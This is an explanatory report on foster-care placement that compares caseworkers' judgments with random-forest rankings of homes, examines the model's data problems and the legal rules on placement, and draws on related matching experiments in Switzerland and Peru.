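# Combining caseworkers' and algorithms' rankings in foster-care placement

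## How a foster placement is decided

Foster care is temporary care that a public agency arranges for a child who cannot safely live with their parents. In the United States, state and county child-welfare agencies run it. Each child needs a placement, which is an assignment to a particular home or facility, and a caseworker usually chooses it by judgment. A statistical model can also rank the available homes by a predicted outcome, such as whether the child will still be there when foster care ends. The model's ranking can differ from the caseworker's, and an agency that has both must decide how to use them.

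The Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard* gives preliminary 2025 figures from the federal Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System (AFCARS). On 30 September 2025, 331,747 children were in foster care, down from 407,332 five years earlier, and 175,008 had entered in the preceding twelve months. The total rose slightly from 2024, which the Bureau attributes to Washington State joining the current reporting format.

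### From removal to a first home

Suppose a teacher reports that a nine-year-old girl seems neglected, and the local agency sends an investigator to her home. If the investigator substantiates the report and the agency removes her, it assigns her a caseworker, who looks for somewhere she can live. *Matching Design with Algorithms and Applications to Foster Care* (Highsmith, 2025), a preliminary draft, describes this process. The caseworker has little time to search, because the county can keep the girl in its custody for only up to several days before she goes to a foster home.

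Counties differ most in how they search for a home. Some caseworkers telephone foster parents themselves, while others send a request to a placement unit, whose staff keep track of open beds. Foster parents can refuse a child. A court reviews the removal on a timetable that varies by state, and in many states a judge can also hear objections to where the agency has placed the child. According to Audacy's *Kids stay in foster care longer than the federal standard*, Missouri has been adding team decision-making meetings, in which the people closest to the child sit down with a facilitator. State officials hoped the meetings would help placements last.

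When a caseworker finds one relative willing to take a child, there may be no other homes to rank. Of the children who entered care in the 2025 federal fiscal year, 43% went first to relatives or other kin and 29% to non-relative foster homes, according to the Children's Bureau. Most of the rest went to group homes, institutions, residential care or therapeutic placements.

Licensed homes are also scarce. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that includes the Children's Bureau, counts 57 licensed foster homes for every 100 children in care (*50 States Join A Home for Every Child*, 2026). ACF officials say the consequences include children staying in office space, teenagers in hotels, and siblings living apart because no home had room for all of them, according to Daily Fly's *ACF Launches National Effort to Increase Foster Home Availability*. The shortage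 varies by place and can ease quickly. ACF's head, who used to run Idaho's system, writes in The Daily Signal's *Delivering on President Trump's Call to Strengthen Foster Care* that Idaho went from 74 homes per 100 children to 104 in a year.

The ratio is only a rough guide to how much choice a caseworker has. Unlicensed relatives look after 17% of the children in care, and those children don't take up licensed homes. But many licensed homes are full or accept only young children. Child Welfare Monitor's *A Home for Every Child*, a critical commentary, adds that some children need months of residential treatment before they can live in any foster home, so more homes alone would not help them. The usefulness of ranking depends on how many open, suitable homes a caseworker has for a particular child that day. If there is only one, a second ranking adds nothing except perhaps a reason to keep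 looking.

### Why the usual practice resembles a serial dictatorship

In most counties, according to Highsmith, the first caseworker to start a search takes the available home he or she likes best, and the next caseworker chooses from what remains. Matching theorists call this kind of procedure a serial dictatorship. Each child in turn gets the best remaining home on the ranking used. Here the children's order is the order in which their caseworkers begin searching.

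Suppose two homes are open, and only Home 1 has a ground-floor bedroom. At ten o'clock, a caseworker places a boy in Home 1, though he would have done almost as well in Home 2. At noon, a second caseworker starts looking for a home for a girl who uses a wheelchair and can live only in Home 1, so the girl gets no home. If her caseworker had started first, both children would have been placed.

The Tuesday outcome is still Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can move one child to a home that child's caseworker prefers without moving another child to a home that his or her caseworker likes less. Moving the girl into Home 1 would push the boy down to his second choice. Highsmith suggests this may be one reason no county he knows of uses a formal matching procedure, since most standard procedures would do little better by the same measure. Practitioners told him in interviews that each choice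 is fairly easy, because the caseworker just picks the home that looks best, but too few placements last across the whole system.

This description is simplified. A supervisor may hold a home back for a child with greater needs, and a foster parent may decline after the caseworker has chosen their home. Homes also open and close from day to day, so the best arrangement for the children being placed one day may look poor two days later.

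### Two rankings of the same homes

The caseworker, who is responsible for the child, ranks the homes in the order they would choose them. The algorithm ranks the same homes by a model's predicted outcome for that child. Highsmith calls the first ranking "preferences" and the second "evaluations". A caseworker may have met the foster parents and know that the child is afraid of dogs, while the model's predictions are based on recorded characteristics of children and homes in past cases.

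A ranking holds less information than a score. If a model gives three homes a 71%, 70% and 45% chance of lasting for a child, the ranking keeps their order but not the fact that the first two are nearly tied. Chances of 31%, 30% and 5% would give the same ranking, even though the best home would then be unlikely to last. Highsmith deals with part of this problem by including "no placement" as an entry in each ranking. Any home below that entry is unacceptable to whoever made the ranking. In practice, "no placement" may mean another night in an office while the search goes on.

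Agencies can also treat a model's top-ranked home as either a recommendation or a binding assignment. The caseworker can override a recommendation by choosing another home, but a binding assignment stands unless someone with authority intervenes. According to Highsmith, most counties are unwilling to let an algorithm replace the caseworker, and he thinks they are right. His procedures combine the caseworker's and the algorithm's rankings into an assignment, which an agency could treat as binding or as advice.

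### Three uses of algorithms in child welfare

Agencies and researchers use predictive tools at three different points, and the evidence from one does not automatically carry over to another.

Staff use risk scores at the earliest stage, to decide whether to investigate a reported family or offer it services. The scores estimate the chance that a child in the family will be maltreated in future. They concern the family the child already lives with and do not assess foster homes.

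Placement-setting recommendations specify the type of care a child in state custody needs, such as an ordinary foster home, a therapeutic foster home or a residential facility. Tools that make these recommendations have existed since at least 1986, when PLACECON appeared. They can narrow the search to a type of care, but not to a particular foster family.

Child-to-home matching is the use of algorithms that produces a ranking as defined above. It requires information about both the child and the home, and a prediction of how well they will suit each other, because a home that suits one child may not suit another.

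Matching is the least studied of these uses. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola et al., 2020) covered 50 papers and agency reports. In 28 of them the model predicted the risk of maltreatment, in 15 it recommended a placement setting, and in two it matched children with foster parents. The other five examined what successful placements have in common. Only 27 of the 50 described a system that existed, and one of those systems did matching. The count is six years old, but it helps explain why so much of the evidence on how staff work with algorithms comes from maltreatment screening.

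Matching for adoption is a further, slower process for children who will not return to their parents. Lindner, in *The U.S. Foster Care System*, describes two ways to do it. Agencies can email prospective parents about a child and wait for replies, or caseworkers can search a register of families. The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange, a state service for children who are hard to place, gave each child and family a compatibility score from 0 to 100. Caseworkers can use such a score to rank families, but these families have applied to become permanent parents, and the caseworker does not need to find the child a home within days.

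### Persistence as a goal

Highsmith uses what child-welfare staff call placement stability as the outcome to predict, but renames it persistence because "stability" has another meaning in matching theory. A placement persists if the child stays in the home until he or she returns to the original family, is adopted by the foster home, or grows too old for foster care. Formally, *Y(c,h)* = 1 if the placement of child *c* in home *h* would persist and 0 if it would not.

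Highsmith examined 2,335,517 placements from 2000 to 2022 and found that 51% persisted, compared with 45% among children with a disability. The sample excludes placements with relatives. It also misses many short placements, because the database records only each child's home at the end of a reporting period. These missing short placements all ended in a move to another placement, so the true share that persist is probably below 51%.

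The federal government measures moves instead. It takes the children who entered care within a twelve-month period and divides their number of placement moves by the days they spent in care. The benchmark in ACF's *CFSR Round 4 Statewide Data Indicators Workbook* (2026) is 4.48 moves per 1,000 days, which ACF calculated from data for October 2020 to September 2021 and then held constant. In the year to September 2025, observed rates ranged from 3.30 in Rhode Island to 13.53 in South Carolina. The 47 states with usable data and the District of Columbia together recorded 123,460 moves over about 24.1 million days, or about 5.1 per 1,000 days, roughly one move for every 195 days in care. The rate appears to have worsened after a period when ACF found it almost flat (4.52 at the start, 4.48 at the end), though some of the difference may come from a change in states' reporting format in between.

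Highsmith notes that having more placements is strongly associated with trauma and worse outcomes. But how long a placement lasts is only a partial measure of how good it is, since a child can stay for years in a home where someone mistreats him. ACF tracks maltreatment in foster care as a separate indicator, with a national figure of 9.07 victimizations per 100,000 days in care. It has another indicator for how many children return to care after leaving.

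Persistence also counts very different endings as successes, such as a girl going home to her mother after four months and a boy spending nine years in one group home, then leaving as an adult with no family. Reunification is the most common exit, at 46% of the children who left care in fiscal 2025, but training a model on persistence does not reward it for favoring homes that help bring reunification about, for instance by being close enough for the parents to visit. Persistence also doesn't measure whether the child can stay at the same school, live with a brother or sister, or have a say in the placement.

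Some good moves count as failures. If an agency places a child with strangers and finds an aunt three weeks later, moving the child to the aunt ends the first placement before foster care ends, so *Y* is 0. The same happens when a teenager finishes residential treatment and moves to a family.

### Legal rules on placement

Federal law limits which homes can be chosen, regardless of either ranking. Most of the general rules are in 42 U.S.C. § 671, *State plan for foster care and adoption assistance*, which sets conditions states must meet to receive federal foster-care money. For example, a prospective foster parent cannot get final approval without a fingerprint-based criminal record check, and some felony convictions disqualify a person where the federal payments apply.

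A state must "consider giving preference" to an adult relative over an unrelated caregiver if the relative meets the state's child-protection standards, but it is not required to give that preference. It must also make diligent efforts to find and notify grandparents and other adult relatives within 30 days of the child's removal, with exceptions for family or domestic violence. The first search for a placement usually takes much less than 30 days, so the state may find a suitable relative after the child has already moved in somewhere else.

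The state must make reasonable efforts to place siblings together unless it documents that doing so would be contrary to the safety or well-being of any of them. If they live apart, it must normally provide for frequent visits or other regular contact. Highsmith's model reflects the duty to place siblings together by treating a home as acceptable only if it can take the whole group. An agency would need an exception to that rule, since on some days no home can take them all.

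The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978, which the Supreme Court left in force in 2023, goes further and sets an order of preference. For foster care the order is:

1. a member of the child's extended family;
2. a foster home that the child's tribe has licensed, approved or specified;
3. an Indian foster home with a licence or approval from a non-Indian authority;
4. an institution that a tribe has approved or an Indian organization runs, with a program suited to the child's needs.

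The agency must follow this order unless there is good cause not to, and the tribe can adopt a different one. The Act covers children who are members of a federally recognized tribe, or who are eligible for membership and have a parent who is a member. An agency therefore has to establish a child's tribal status early. According to Counsel Stack, a legal website, a recent amendment requires states to set out how they will give tribes timely notice of custody proceedings.

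The Multiethnic Placement Act of 1994, which Congress tightened in 1996, bars agencies that receive federal funds from delaying or denying a foster placement on the basis of the race, color or national origin of the child or the foster parent. Congress exempted the Indian Child Welfare Act from this rule.

An agency should apply most of these rules as a filter, before anyone ranks the homes. A developer might instead build them into the score, for example by adding five percentage points to the predicted persistence of every relative's home. An unrelated home that had scored six points higher would still come first, and nobody would have considered the relative as the law requires. With a filter, staff can see which rule removed a home and who approved an exception. If the rules set an order of preference, the filter should work in steps. The caseworker and the model rank only the homes in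 the highest category with a home available, and a person must record the reason before the search moves down a category.

Ineligible homes can also distort a combined ranking if they stay on the list. Suppose an agency adds each home's two positions and picks the home with the lowest total. The caseworker ranks four homes A, X, Y, B and the algorithm ranks them B, A, X, Y. Home A wins with 1 + 2 = 3, while B has 4 + 1 = 5. But the child cannot go to X, which has not passed its background check, or to Y, which cannot take the child's brother. If the agency removes both, the caseworker's order is A, B and the algorithm's is B, A, so the remaining homes tie at three points each.

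The rule on race needs different handling because it restricts the reasons for preferring one home to another and doesn't remove any home from the list. It therefore applies to both the caseworker's judgment and the model's input data. Deleting the race column may not be enough, since other recorded facts, such as a neighborhood, can carry much of the same information.

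## How an algorithm ranks foster homes

Once staff have ruled out the homes that a child cannot go to, a model can rank the rest. To build one, a developer chooses an outcome and trains the model to predict it from records of past placements. When a new child needs a home, the model predicts the outcome for every open home and ranks the homes by those predictions. Highsmith built such a model to predict persistence, but he made it for a simulated market, so it has not been used to place real children.

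### From past placements to a ranked list

Highsmith started with more than fifteen million yearly records from AFCARS, the federal foster-care database. He kept in-state placements in non-relative foster homes, group homes and institutions, and left out children waiting for adoption. He also dropped records with missing demographic details, and placements whose outcomes were unknown because they were still under way when the data ended. About 2.3 million placements remained. He trained the model on a random 75% of them and tested it on the other 25%.

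The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts placements into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts, such as whether the child is over twelve or whether the placement is a group home. To choose a question, the training program measures how well each candidate separates the placements that lasted from those that did not. Highsmith used the Gini measure, which equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a group in which a share *p* of placements lasted. An evenly mixed group scores 0.5, the worst possible value. A question that divides that group into two equal halves, in which 80% and 20% of placements lasted, improves the score to 0.32 in each half.

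A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many different trees. Each tree trains on its own random sample of placements, and each question in a tree can use only a random few of the recorded facts. Highsmith grew 100 trees.

To score a home for a new child, the program runs the details of the child and the home through all 100 trees, and each tree votes "persists" or "does not persist". The majority vote is the prediction. Because a yes-or-no prediction leaves many homes tied, Highsmith ranks them by the share of trees that voted "persists". If four homes get 82, 64, 47 and 31 "persists" votes, they rank in that order, and the forest predicts that the child would stay in either of the top two.

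A home with 82 votes does not necessarily have an 82% chance of keeping the child. But Highsmith found that the forest was wrong most often when the vote was close to even, and less often toward either extreme, so the order of two homes with 52 and 49 votes means very little.

### How often the forest is wrong

The forest was right about 77% of the test placements. Someone who predicted that every placement would last would have been right about 59% of them. Out of every 100 test placements, the results were:

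| | Forest predicted it would last | Forest predicted it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Placement lasted | 44 | 15 |
| Placement did not last | 8 | 33 |

When the forest predicted that a placement would last, it was right 85% of the time (44 of 52). Its predictions of failure were less reliable, since 31% of those placements lasted (15 of 48).

If the forest wrongly predicts that a placement will last, an unsuitable home moves up the list. The child may go there and have to move again, but the failure leaves a record that could improve the model. If the forest wrongly predicts failure, a good home moves down the list. The caseworker probably never tries it for that child, so nobody discovers the mistake. On these figures, an agency that refused to use any home with a prediction of failure would turn away many homes where the child would have stayed.

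In the test data 59% of placements lasted, compared with 51% in the full dataset. Highsmith attributes the difference to the table covering only the test data, but a random quarter of 2.3 million placements should match the whole to within a fraction of a percentage point. The axes of his chart may be the wrong way round. If so, 52% of the test placements lasted, which is close to the 51% in the full dataset. The forest would then have been right 75% of the time when it predicted success, and only 19% of the placements it predicted would fail would have lasted. But Highsmith gives the same error rates in his text as in the chart, so this is only a guess.

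Even if the 77% is correct, it is weak evidence that the forest ranks homes well. Each test placement pairs one child with one home, while a ranking compares several homes for the same child. Suppose a model gives every home a 90% chance of success with a toddler who has no recorded difficulties, and a 20% chance with a teenager who has already moved six times. It could be right about most placements and still be useless for choosing a home for either child.

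### What staff would know on placement day

A model can only use facts available when the caseworker needs the ranking. Highsmith says he removed information that emerges later, such as the number of days the child spent in the placement. However, his chart of the most influential features includes the total days a child has spent in foster care and the days since the child's latest removal from home.

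The National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect (NDACAN), which distributes the AFCARS files, calculates both figures itself and lists them in its *AFCARS Foster Care Annual File Code Book* (2021). They probably count days up to the end of the reporting year or the child's exit from care. If so, they include days spent in the placement whose outcome the forest is supposed to predict.

Suppose a boy enters care on 1 June, goes straight to a foster home and returns to his parents on 30 July. His record would show 59 days since removal, all in that home, but the figure was zero on 1 June, when his caseworker needed a ranking. A forest can do well on the test data by learning which lengths of stay tend to end in a return home, but it would lose this advantage with a new child. The 77% may therefore be too high, which Highsmith could check by recalculating the counts up to the day of placement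 and testing the forest again. The length of an earlier, completed stay in care, which is also in his chart, does not have this problem because it is already known at placement.

The ages of foster parents are also hard to interpret. Highsmith gave the forest their years of birth but not the year of the placement. A foster mother born in 1970 was 30 in the oldest records and about 52 in the newest. Her birth year therefore partly indicates when the placement happened, and the forest's results may reflect changes in policy or record-keeping over two decades.

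The records also contain little about the home beyond the type of setting and the foster parents' birth years, race and ethnicity. Two couples with the same details would get the same prediction, even if one lived next door to the child's school. An agency would need legal advice before using the racial data, given the Multiethnic Placement Act's limits.

Finally, the short placements missing from AFCARS can reverse a ranking. The file keeps only each child's most recent placement of the year, according to NDACAN's *AFCARS AB Foster Care File User's Guide* (2025). Suppose ten children go to group homes and ten go to foster families. In the group homes, six children move within weeks and four stay until they leave care. In the families, five stay until they leave care and five move the following year. If the data omit the six short placements, the group homes seem to have kept every child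 and the families only half. A model trained on these records would rank group homes above foster families, although fewer children stayed in them. Group homes have the highest persistence in Highsmith's data, at 53%, but it is not clear whether missing records are the reason.

Better data should become available, because federal rules have required states to report all of a child's placements since the 2023 fiscal year. But as of June 2025, NDACAN was still releasing the files in the old format to keep them consistent while states changed their systems.

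### Homes where the child never lived

If five homes are open to a child and the caseworker chooses one, the records show only how that placement turned out, so nobody learns whether the child would have stayed in any of the other four. This is called the selective labels problem. It would matter less if caseworkers chose at random, but they often choose based on things the records leave out.

In a hypothetical group of 13-year-old boys with identical records, half are aggressive toward younger children, and their caseworkers know which ones. The caseworkers send the calm boys to families with toddlers and the aggressive boys to experienced foster parents who have no young children. Calm boys stay 80% of the time in either kind of home. Aggressive boys stay 50% of the time with the experienced foster parents, but would stay only 20% of the time in a family with toddlers.

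The records will show that 80% of placements in families with toddlers lasted, compared with 50% of placements with experienced foster parents. A model trained on them would rank families with toddlers first for every boy in the group. If an agency followed that ranking, the aggressive boys' chance of staying would fall from 50% to 20%. Experienced foster parents are the better choice for the group as a whole, since 65% of the boys would stay if all were placed with them, compared with 50% if all were placed in families with toddlers.

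The model in this example predicts accurately as long as caseworkers keep choosing homes as they did before. It estimates how often a placement lasts *given that a caseworker chose it*. But to rank homes, an agency needs to know what would happen if it sent the child to each one, which is a causal question. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, because the boys' aggression would also be missing from those.

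Highsmith acknowledges that he is not estimating causal effects, and that finding out which matches would last would take extensive causal analysis. In his main simulations, he treats the forest's predictions as the truth. He then reruns the simulations with some outcomes flipped, at the error rates he found in the test data. But those error rates come from placements that caseworkers chose, and the forest could be wrong much more often about the combinations they avoided.

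### Whether different children need different homes

Ranking homes separately for each child is useful only if some homes suit one child better than another. If the same few homes were best for every child, the algorithm would produce the same ranking each time. The algorithm could still help decide which child gets a good home, but changing which child goes to which home would do little to raise the number of placements that last.

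Highsmith looked for such differences in 100 small simulated markets, each with children and homes from a single county. For each home where the forest predicted that a child would stay, he calculated the share of the other children predicted to stay there too. The average was 0.335. He concludes that children have largely different sets of good homes, and that earlier research had not measured this.

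However, the figure could also be low because some children would stay in any home and others in none. If two of five children would stay in any home and the other three in none, every home is good for each of the two, but only one of the other four children would stay there. The overlap is then 0.25, which is lower than Highsmith's figure, even though the choice of home makes no difference to any of the children. In Highsmith's simulations, changing which child went to which home did raise predicted persistence, which suggests that the forest's predictions vary from home to home, but he mostly measured the gain with the same predictions.

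Stronger evidence comes from refugee placement. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that recommended where in Switzerland refugees should live. It predicted each adult's employment in all 26 cantons from a few facts, such as age, nationality and native language. Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly gave each refugee or family either the algorithm's recommendation or one that imitated the usual procedure. Placement officers did not know which kind they were seeing, and followed 97% of the recommendations.

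Both groups had the same quotas for each canton, so any improvement had to come from a better fit between people and places, not from sending more people to places with plenty of jobs. Over three years, refugees with algorithmic recommendations were in work for 2.2 percentage points more of their months than the other group, which was in work for 22.3%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 4.33 points, so the average effect could be very small.

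The gain was 3.9 points for people placed in 2022 and 2023, but indistinguishable from zero for those placed in 2020 and 2021. Bansak and colleagues had not specified this comparison in advance, but they offer a plausible explanation. The algorithm had learned from records that predated the pandemic, and during the pandemic the cantons it ranked highest did no better than those it ranked somewhat lower. Foster care could also change after an algorithm is trained, for example because of a new law or a sudden loss of homes. Highsmith's test would not reveal this weakness, because his training and test placements come from the same years. Training on older placements and testing on newer ones would be more informative.

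The trial is also a useful check on simulations. An earlier simulation, based on past Swiss records, predicted that better matching would raise employment by 11 percentage points. In the trial, individual employment after three years rose by 4.6 points. Part of the difference is due to rules that the simulation ignored, including quotas by nationality. When Bansak and colleagues calculated the expected gain under the real rules for the 2022 and 2023 arrivals, they got 3.0 points, slightly less than the 3.9 they observed.

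Foster care is probably a harder case. Swiss officials normally assign refugees by quota and without meeting them, so the past records are fairly close to a random experiment. A caseworker who has met both the child and the foster parents will choose much more selectively, so the records are a less reliable guide to how other placements would turn out.

### Scores without a predicted outcome

An agency can also rank homes by a compatibility score like the Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange's, which doesn't require training a model on past outcomes. A simple version might give a home 40 points for accepting the child's age, 30 for accepting the child's behavioral needs, 20 for having room for a sibling and 10 for being near the child's school. A home that meets every condition except room for the sibling gets 80.

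Caseworkers can see exactly how such a score is calculated and dispute the weights. Because the weights do not come from past placements, they cannot reproduce caseworkers' past choices the way a trained model can, but they do depend on the designers' beliefs about what matters. To find out whether homes with 80 points do better than homes with 70, an agency would still have to compare outcomes, where it would face the selective labels problem.

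Questionnaires can supply information that administrative records lack. Foster parents might say which behaviors they feel able to handle, and staff could compare the answers with an assessment of the child. Saxena and colleagues found that 30 of the 50 papers they reviewed used psychometric scales, which turn answers about a child's or parent's needs, strengths and risks into scores. Very few papers used information about the foster parents. Two included the foster parents' preferences, one included their past performance, and one included their training or certificates.

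Developers sometimes put questionnaire answers into a statistical model and keep only the items that predict best on average. Critics object that an item can hardly matter for most children and still be decisive for one. A fear of dogs, for example, would probably be too rare to get much weight in a model, but it would rule out a home with two large dogs.

A still simpler approach is to record only which homes are suitable and allow ties. Highsmith (2026), in *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching*, applies this to a nonprofit organization that finds emergency host homes for children. The organization currently texts every host home, and the first to reply can take the child. Highsmith proposes that when several homes suit a child equally well, the organization consider which of them later children are likely to need. In his simulations, this produced about 10% more matches than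 choosing at random among equally good homes. Sorting homes by a random forest's votes would hide such ties.

Language models could eventually add detail from caseworkers' notes, but two recent studies use them for tasks other than ranking foster homes. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study done with a Canadian child-welfare agency, examines how caseworkers set and track goals for families, and why some cases take longer than average. In *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a language model reads a case note and one of the family's goals, then classifies whether the note records progress toward that goal.

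Machine learning can also help after a child has moved in. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) gives the example of a tool that helps caseworkers decide which children to refer to services that support unstable placements. The tool must predict whether a child's current placement will break down, but it does not have to compare that home with others.

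A developer who used case notes to rank homes would have to check when each note was written. A note from three weeks into a placement might mention that the foster parents were already asking for the child to leave. Including such notes would make the model look much more accurate in testing, but they don't exist yet on the day the caseworker has to choose a home.

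## How caseworkers rank homes, and why the two rankings differ

A caseworker who chooses a home by judgment doesn't need to write down a full ranking. Researchers have studied how caseworkers choose by listening to them compare families and by drawing inferences from the placements they made.

### Comparing families aloud

In *Heuristic decision-making in foster care matching*, Zeijlmans, López López and colleagues gave 20 Dutch practitioners invented descriptions of children and foster families. The practitioners thought aloud as they decided which family would suit a child best. The researchers then looked for heuristics, rules of thumb that simplify a decision by ignoring some of the information.

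In the study, practitioners considered more than one family before deciding, so there was little sign that they settled on a family just because it was the first to come to mind. They rejected families over a single negative point. Among the remaining families, the number of positive points and the balance of positive to negative points predicted which one they chose.

Rejecting a family over one point can be sensible, for instance if the family has large dogs and the child fears them. Counting points is riskier, because it gives small advantages the same weight as large ones. Suppose a boy has epilepsy. One family lives near his school, has a garden, shares his religion and likes football, but has never dealt with a seizure. Another has only two points in its favor: the foster mother is a nurse, and the boy already knows her. The first family wins by four to two, or three to two if the caseworker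 subtracts a point for its inexperience with seizures.

The total number of points a practitioner mentioned about a family, good and bad together, also predicted whether they chose it. Zeijlmans and colleagues suggest this might be confirmation bias, in which people settle on an answer early and then look for reasons to support it. Or practitioners may talk longer about a family they are seriously considering. Because the children were invented, the study can't show whether the choices would have worked out.

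### What placements in Los Angeles imply

Robinson-Cortés (2021), in *Who Gets Placed Where and Why?*, studied 2,358 placements that Los Angeles County made in January and February 2011. About 51% ended in disruption, meaning the child moved to another foster home, and half of those moves came within 74 days. Another 42% ended when the child left care for a permanent home, usually with the birth family.

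He treats each regional office's placements on a given day as a choice among possible arrangements. If two children need homes and two homes are open, there are two ways to place them, and he assumes that the office chose the one it valued more. From many such days he estimates how much the offices valued different outcomes. In his model, the value of a placement that lasts *T* days and ends for reason *R* is:

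*u* = *μ*<sub>R</sub> + *φ*<sub>R</sub> log *T* + a term for the time until the child is too old for foster care

Here *μ*<sub>R</sub> is the value of the ending itself, and *φ*<sub>R</sub> is the value of a longer stay before that ending. The logarithm means that going from 10 days to 20 counts as much as going from 100 to 200.

The offices' choices imply that they valued an exit to a permanent home most and a disruption least, and no length of stay reversed that order. But *φ*<sub>R</sub> was negative. The offices acted as though they would rather a disruption happened early than late, especially for younger children, and they also preferred exits to permanent homes to happen soon.

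Robinson-Cortés also estimates that, compared with living with relatives, living in a foster home run by the county or a nonprofit agency raised the chance of disruption by about 32 percentage points, and a group home raised it by 17. Each extra year of the child's age added 1.4 points, and each extra mile between the home and the child's school added 0.4.

The estimates of what offices valued depend on the strong assumption that each office knew the true chances of every outcome in every home. If an office kept choosing distant homes because its staff wrongly believed that distance doesn't matter, the estimates would make it look less concerned about disruption than it is, because the model doesn't allow for mistaken beliefs. The estimates also ignore the duty to place siblings together.

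### Different goals

A caseworker's ranking can differ from the algorithm's for six reasons: different goals, information missing from the records, errors of judgment, errors in the model, random inconsistency, and attention to one child rather than all the children waiting. Several can contribute to one disagreement, so an agency usually has to look at many cases to tell them apart.

Highsmith separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about which home will achieve a shared goal. Suppose a girl has a 75% chance of staying in Home A until she leaves foster care and a 65% chance in Home B. Home B is a short walk from her mother, who wants to visit every evening. The caseworker accepts both percentages and still ranks Home B first, because she thinks the visits are worth the extra risk of a move.

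More data on persistence would not settle this disagreement, because the caseworker already agrees with the algorithm's predictions about persistence. Research could show whether frequent visits help children return home, and that might change the caseworker's mind, but someone would still have to weigh a better chance of going home against a lower chance of another move. If the caseworker had instead put the girl's chance of staying in Home B at 85%, the disagreement would be about a fact, and data on outcomes for similar children could help resolve it.

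An agency can ask the caseworker to rank the homes again, only by how likely the child is to stay, to test whether the two rankings differ because of goals. If the new ranking matches the algorithm's, the original disagreement was about goals, and training caseworkers to predict better whether a child will stay would not help. The agency's leaders should then decide openly which goals count, with advice from families and the courts. They should also either change the outcome that the algorithm predicts or let caseworkers weigh the other goals.

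The Los Angeles estimates suggest a less obvious difference in goals. The county's offices seem to have preferred that children go home earlier, but persistence doesn't measure how soon a child goes home. A caseworker with that preference could reasonably choose a home with slightly lower predicted persistence if placing the child there made an early return more likely.

Highsmith has designed an experiment that would give caseworkers and the algorithm the same goal. In each of five rounds, a caseworker would rank five homes for an invented child. She would gain 50 cents if the child persisted in the assigned home, lose 50 cents if the child did not, and lose 20 cents if the child got no home. To maximize her expected earnings, she should rank "no placement" above any home where she thinks the child has less than a 30% chance of persisting. Highsmith had not run the experiment when he released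 his draft in August 2025.

The design would also remove most private information, since the caseworkers would be given the same facts as the model. Because the children are invented, Highsmith would use his random forest's predictions to decide which placements count as persisting. A caseworker who spotted a weakness in the forest would therefore lose money by acting on it. The experiment could show how far caseworkers disagree with the forest when both rank homes by expected persistence, but not which of them is right.

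In the meantime he has simulated caseworkers by assuming that they match children and foster parents by race. The forest predicted that their placements would be barely better than random assignment. Because the matching rule was assumed, this doesn't show that real caseworkers choose badly. *Racial Matching in Foster Care Placements and Subsequent Placement Stability* (LaBrenz, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found a positive association between racial matching and stability in national data, but federal law limits an agency's use of race.

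### Information missing from the records

A caseworker may know that a foster father is about to have surgery, or that a teenager's best friend lives next door to one of the homes. If the database doesn't include such a fact, the caseworker can have good reason to reverse the algorithm's ranking.

Robinson-Cortés allows for this by assuming, without testing it, that when staff choose a placement they know things about it that he can't see. In his estimates, a placement one standard deviation riskier than average on these hidden factors starts with about two and a half times the usual risk of disruption. But his model includes only the child's age, the type of home and the distance to school, so some of what he counts as hidden is probably in the county's files.

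To find out whether caseworkers have useful private knowledge, an agency can compare placements with the same predicted chance of lasting. If the ones where caseworkers overrode the algorithm's ranking last more often than the others, the caseworkers probably knew something relevant, and their written reasons should mention facts that the model doesn't have. The agency should let caseworkers keep acting on such facts and start recording the ones that come up often. It still won't know how the children would have done in the homes that caseworkers passed over, because of the selective labels problem.

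### An experiment on managers' knowledge in Peru

An experiment outside child welfare shows what an organization can lose when an algorithm replaces people who have this kind of knowledge. In 2023 Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, had a backlog of cases against companies. Managers normally assigned each case to a legal analyst. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment in which OEFA randomly divided its analysts into two groups, one that received cases from an algorithm and one that received them from managers. The final sample covered 1,405 cases, with 56 analysts in the algorithm group and 39 in the manager group.

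The algorithm used each case's complexity, its legal deadline and the expected time for each stage of the work. It filled every analyst's list up to a set capacity, to maximize the number of cases finished. But it had no measure of how well an analyst wrote or worked under pressure, which managers partly knew from daily contact.

By the end of December, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8% of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences between sectors, cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 10 points to none. Without the adjustments for cases and analysts, the estimate was 4.3 points and far from statistically significant. The researchers found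 no clear difference in fines or in how often companies appealed.

The likely explanation is that managers gave difficult cases to people who could handle them. On the managers' lists, experienced analysts were 15 points more likely than others to get a complex case. On the algorithm's lists, the difference was only 3 points, which could be chance. Most of the harm from the algorithm also seemed to occur on complex cases, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the difference between complex and simple cases was only marginally significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

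In foster care, the children correspond to the cases, the foster homes to the analysts, and the caseworkers to the managers. Highsmith's forest has a gap similar to the one in OEFA's algorithm, because it has almost no information about what foster parents are good at. An agency that let such a model assign children without staff input could lose what its staff know, such as which foster parents stay calm when a teenager runs away.

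But OEFA's managers worked with their analysts every day, while a caseworker may never have met the foster parents. Placement-unit staff who speak to the same foster parents every week are more like those managers. The managers also had fewer analysts to think about than usual, because the algorithm was handling the rest, so they may have chosen more carefully than they normally could.

OEFA's algorithm also did not predict how well a particular analyst would handle a particular case. An algorithm that used such predictions might do better. *Reforming Rotations* simulates assigning maltreatment cases to child-protection investigators using estimates of each investigator's performance. In the simulations, better assignment reduced unnecessary foster placements by up to 14% and left fewer maltreatment cases undetected. The Swiss refugee algorithm also made a prediction for each pairing and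 raised employment slightly, though the officials there had little personal knowledge of the refugees.

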